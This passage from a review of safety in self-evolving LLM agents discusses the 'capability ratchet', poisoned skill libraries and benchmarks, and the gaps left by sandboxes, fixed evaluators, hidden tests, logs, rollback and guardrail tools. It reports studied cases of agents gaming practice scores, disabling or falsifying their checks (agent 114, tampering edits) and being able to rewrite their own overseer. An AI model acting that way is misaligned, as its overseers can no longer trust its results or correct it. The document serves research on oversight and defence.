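If selection rewards usefulness, it may preserve a tool that is both useful and dangerous. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* argues that this leads to a "capability ratchet", in which an agent creates a dangerous tool, the tool proves useful, and every later version inherits it. Over time the agent gains dangerous abilities but never loses any. In its strongest form, the argument is that this process can't be reversed.

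That version of the claim is too strong for agents in general. UCT removes tools that it rarely uses, and in Xu's experiment the agent lost much of its ability on GAIA2 while learning another benchmark. The claim is more plausible if limited to tools that the agent uses often and whose dangers don't affect the score.

Researchers have tested parts of this version. The survey's own test used two open-source assistants and 40 attack scenarios. In Hermes, the one with built-in self-improvement, all 40 harmful payloads persisted. This shows that planted harmful material can survive, but not that an agent would create such material itself or that selection would favour it over a safe alternative.

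*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of four assistants and several methods for turning experience into skills, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each combination went through 25 series of tasks. A series began with nine malicious and nine related harmless tasks in alternating groups of three, and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. The environment was reset after every task, and only the skill library carried over.

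The malicious tasks contained an unsafe step within an otherwise useful procedure. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 caused harm there, even though nobody asked them to do anything harmful. On average, 13.1% of tasks in the new session led to harm. Replacing the malicious tasks with harmless ones lowered the figure to 1.5%. The unsafe skills came mainly from the malicious tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would arise in ordinary use.

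Mao and colleagues also compared ways of managing the library on one assistant, OpenClaw, with 150 new-session tasks for each.

| Library management | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Selection by usefulness alone | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw (fixed security rules) | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
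| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Selection by usefulness alone reduced the number of tasks with harm from 32 to 12, which is evidence against the view that harm can only increase. But the assistant still retrieved unsafe skills almost as often as before, so many of them stayed in the library. The tampering audit also found early edits that survived dozens of rounds of selection, though most of these edits were probably not dangerous tools.

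SafeEvolve, the researchers' own method, checks skills twice. When the agent writes a skill, one model looks for unsafe passages and another can delete or narrow them but not add anything. Later, the system ranks skills by usefulness and risk, and retires those linked to harmful results. This greatly reduced unsafe retrieval, but the agent produced only one fewer harmful result than with SecureClaw and completed 29 fewer tasks. Mao and colleagues emphasise that usefulness fell by only 0.4 points during the learning phase, but it fell by 12.7 in the new session. SafeEvolve-UP, which tests whether a repaired skill still works, recovered most of this loss.

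No experiment has yet taken dangerous tools that arose from ordinary tasks and tracked them over many generations, which would be the most direct test of the ratchet.

Harmful material can also enter through the benchmarks that guide an agent's edits. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that poisoned benchmarks could lead SICA and Hyperagents, both essentially unmodified, to write insecure code on later neutral tasks. This often persisted even after the agents evolved further on clean benchmarks. The attack did not work on the DGM until the researchers changed one of its internal prompts.

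### When edits outpace review

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues warn that systems able to modify themselves increasingly freely could evolve far faster than people can audit or interpret them. They say safeguards such as sandboxes may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable. They also doubt that absolute guarantees or full understanding should be the only standard for safety. They consider it a central challenge to weigh the benefits of these systems against how much people are willing to trust them without constant checking.

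Their experiments don't test this forecast. The DGM paper raises the related possibility that repeated edits could make an agent's code too complex for people to follow.

Reviewing every edit by hand would take a lot of work, even at the scale of today's experiments. The audit covered about 450 iterations of Hyperagents, and at half an hour each, a reviewer would need 225 hours, or more than five working weeks. Tampering can also be easy to miss. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a mostly useful change contained two lines that falsified a stored result. A model can read the edits much faster and for very little money, but the one Wang and colleagues used missed a quarter of the planted tampering.

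### What each safeguard leaves open

The safety survey divides self-evolving systems into 25 combinations of a component and a stage of the loop, and rates 17 as having no effective defence. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Still, each common safeguard has a clear gap.

Both the DGM and Hyperagents ran in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access. Sandboxing limits the damage a faulty edit can do to the computer and outside systems, but it does not protect the experiment's results. Agent 114, for example, defeated its check without leaving the sandbox.

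Sandboxes can also fail, as they did at AI laboratories in 2026, but those failures don't show that an agent becomes more likely to escape when it rewrites its own code.

A fixed evaluator stops the agent from rewriting the scoring rules, but it can still reward the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues note that their paper-review agents learned to reproduce the decisions of past conferences, including any biases in them. Agents that improve by this measure could make those biases worse, even without cheating.

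Hidden tests keep the agent from learning the answers but, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, don't stop it from gaming the practice score during the search. A final test can reveal a false gain only if it measures the behaviour differently. New tasks wouldn't have exposed agent 114, because the disabled check would have given it a perfect score on those too. A better test would have recorded tool calls in a separate program that the agent couldn't edit.

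Logs let people find out later what happened. The tampering audit would have been impossible without the published records of edits. But a log prevents nothing unless someone reads it, and it is unreliable if the agent controls what goes into it. Logs also need enough detail. Wang and colleagues couldn't trace the ancestry of ADAS's agents because the published files didn't show which version each one came from.

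Human approval can stop a harmful edit before it takes effect if the reviewer recognises it. The DGM evaluates its changes without human intervention, and the test of MOSS skipped the user's approval, so neither experiment shows how many harmful edits a reviewer would catch or how quickly people would start approving changes without reading them.

Rollback restores an earlier version of the agent, and MOSS does this automatically when a new version fails to run. For subtler problems, people have to notice the problem and know when it began. If a questionable edit entered in the first ten rounds, the last clean version may be little better than the seed. They could instead remove just that edit, but later code may depend on it. Rollback also can't undo the agent's actions outside its own files, such as sending a message.

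Guardrail tools are programs that check an agent's actions and block unsafe ones. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe EVOLVE, a system that writes new guardrails for unfamiliar risks. It combines each new tool with similar ones in its library, and a separate auditor checks the result before reuse. On three safety benchmarks with four models each, EVOLVE separated safe from unsafe behaviour better than four other methods in all 12 comparisons. In a test with a real robot arm, it blocked an instruction to swing a knife.

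On average, over 20% of newly written guardrails had security vulnerabilities, and the share reached 50% for one combination of model and domain. The auditor reduced the vulnerable share from 44.78% to 8.20% for programming tasks with a DeepSeek model, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for financial tasks with GPT-4o. A faulty guardrail that passes the audit can still spread through reuse. A language model judged the guardrails both before and after the audit, so any flaw it can't detect would be missing from both sets of figures. Yang and colleagues tested the system on risky requests and actions, so the results don't show whether it would also detect a harmful edit to an agent's own scaffold.

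A safeguard protects much less if it is part of the code that the agent may change. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* points out that the safeguard then becomes one more thing to optimise. For example, SICA could rewrite its own overseer.

### What a fixed part costs

Putting a safeguard out of the agent's reach protects it, but also stops the agent from improving it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't improve its own search while the rules that choose and evaluate hyperagents stay fixed. In the DGM, they fixed the search procedure because their computing budget was limited and they expected that evolving the procedure too could take exponentially more compute.

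Freezing the editor left most hyperagent runs without progress on paper review, whereas fixing the rule for choosing parents did no measurable harm. This suggests that designers lose little by controlling selection, though an editable selection rule might do better in a longer search.

Preventing the agent from changing the evaluator has a different drawback, because the agent then can't correct the evaluator's mistakes. A strict boundary would have blocked any attempt to cheat, but it would also have stopped the evolved AIDE agent from repairing a faulty scoring script. One compromise is to let the agent report suspected faults for a person to correct, although this again depends on someone having time to review them.

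Self-modification might also improve safety if the score rewarded it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could develop better safeguards or make its own workings easier to understand. Agent 96 gives this some support, since it reduced invented tool use without defeating the check, but Agent 114 shows how the same goal can go wrong. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues also suggest exploring a part of the system that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. People would have to find and correct any flaws in that part.
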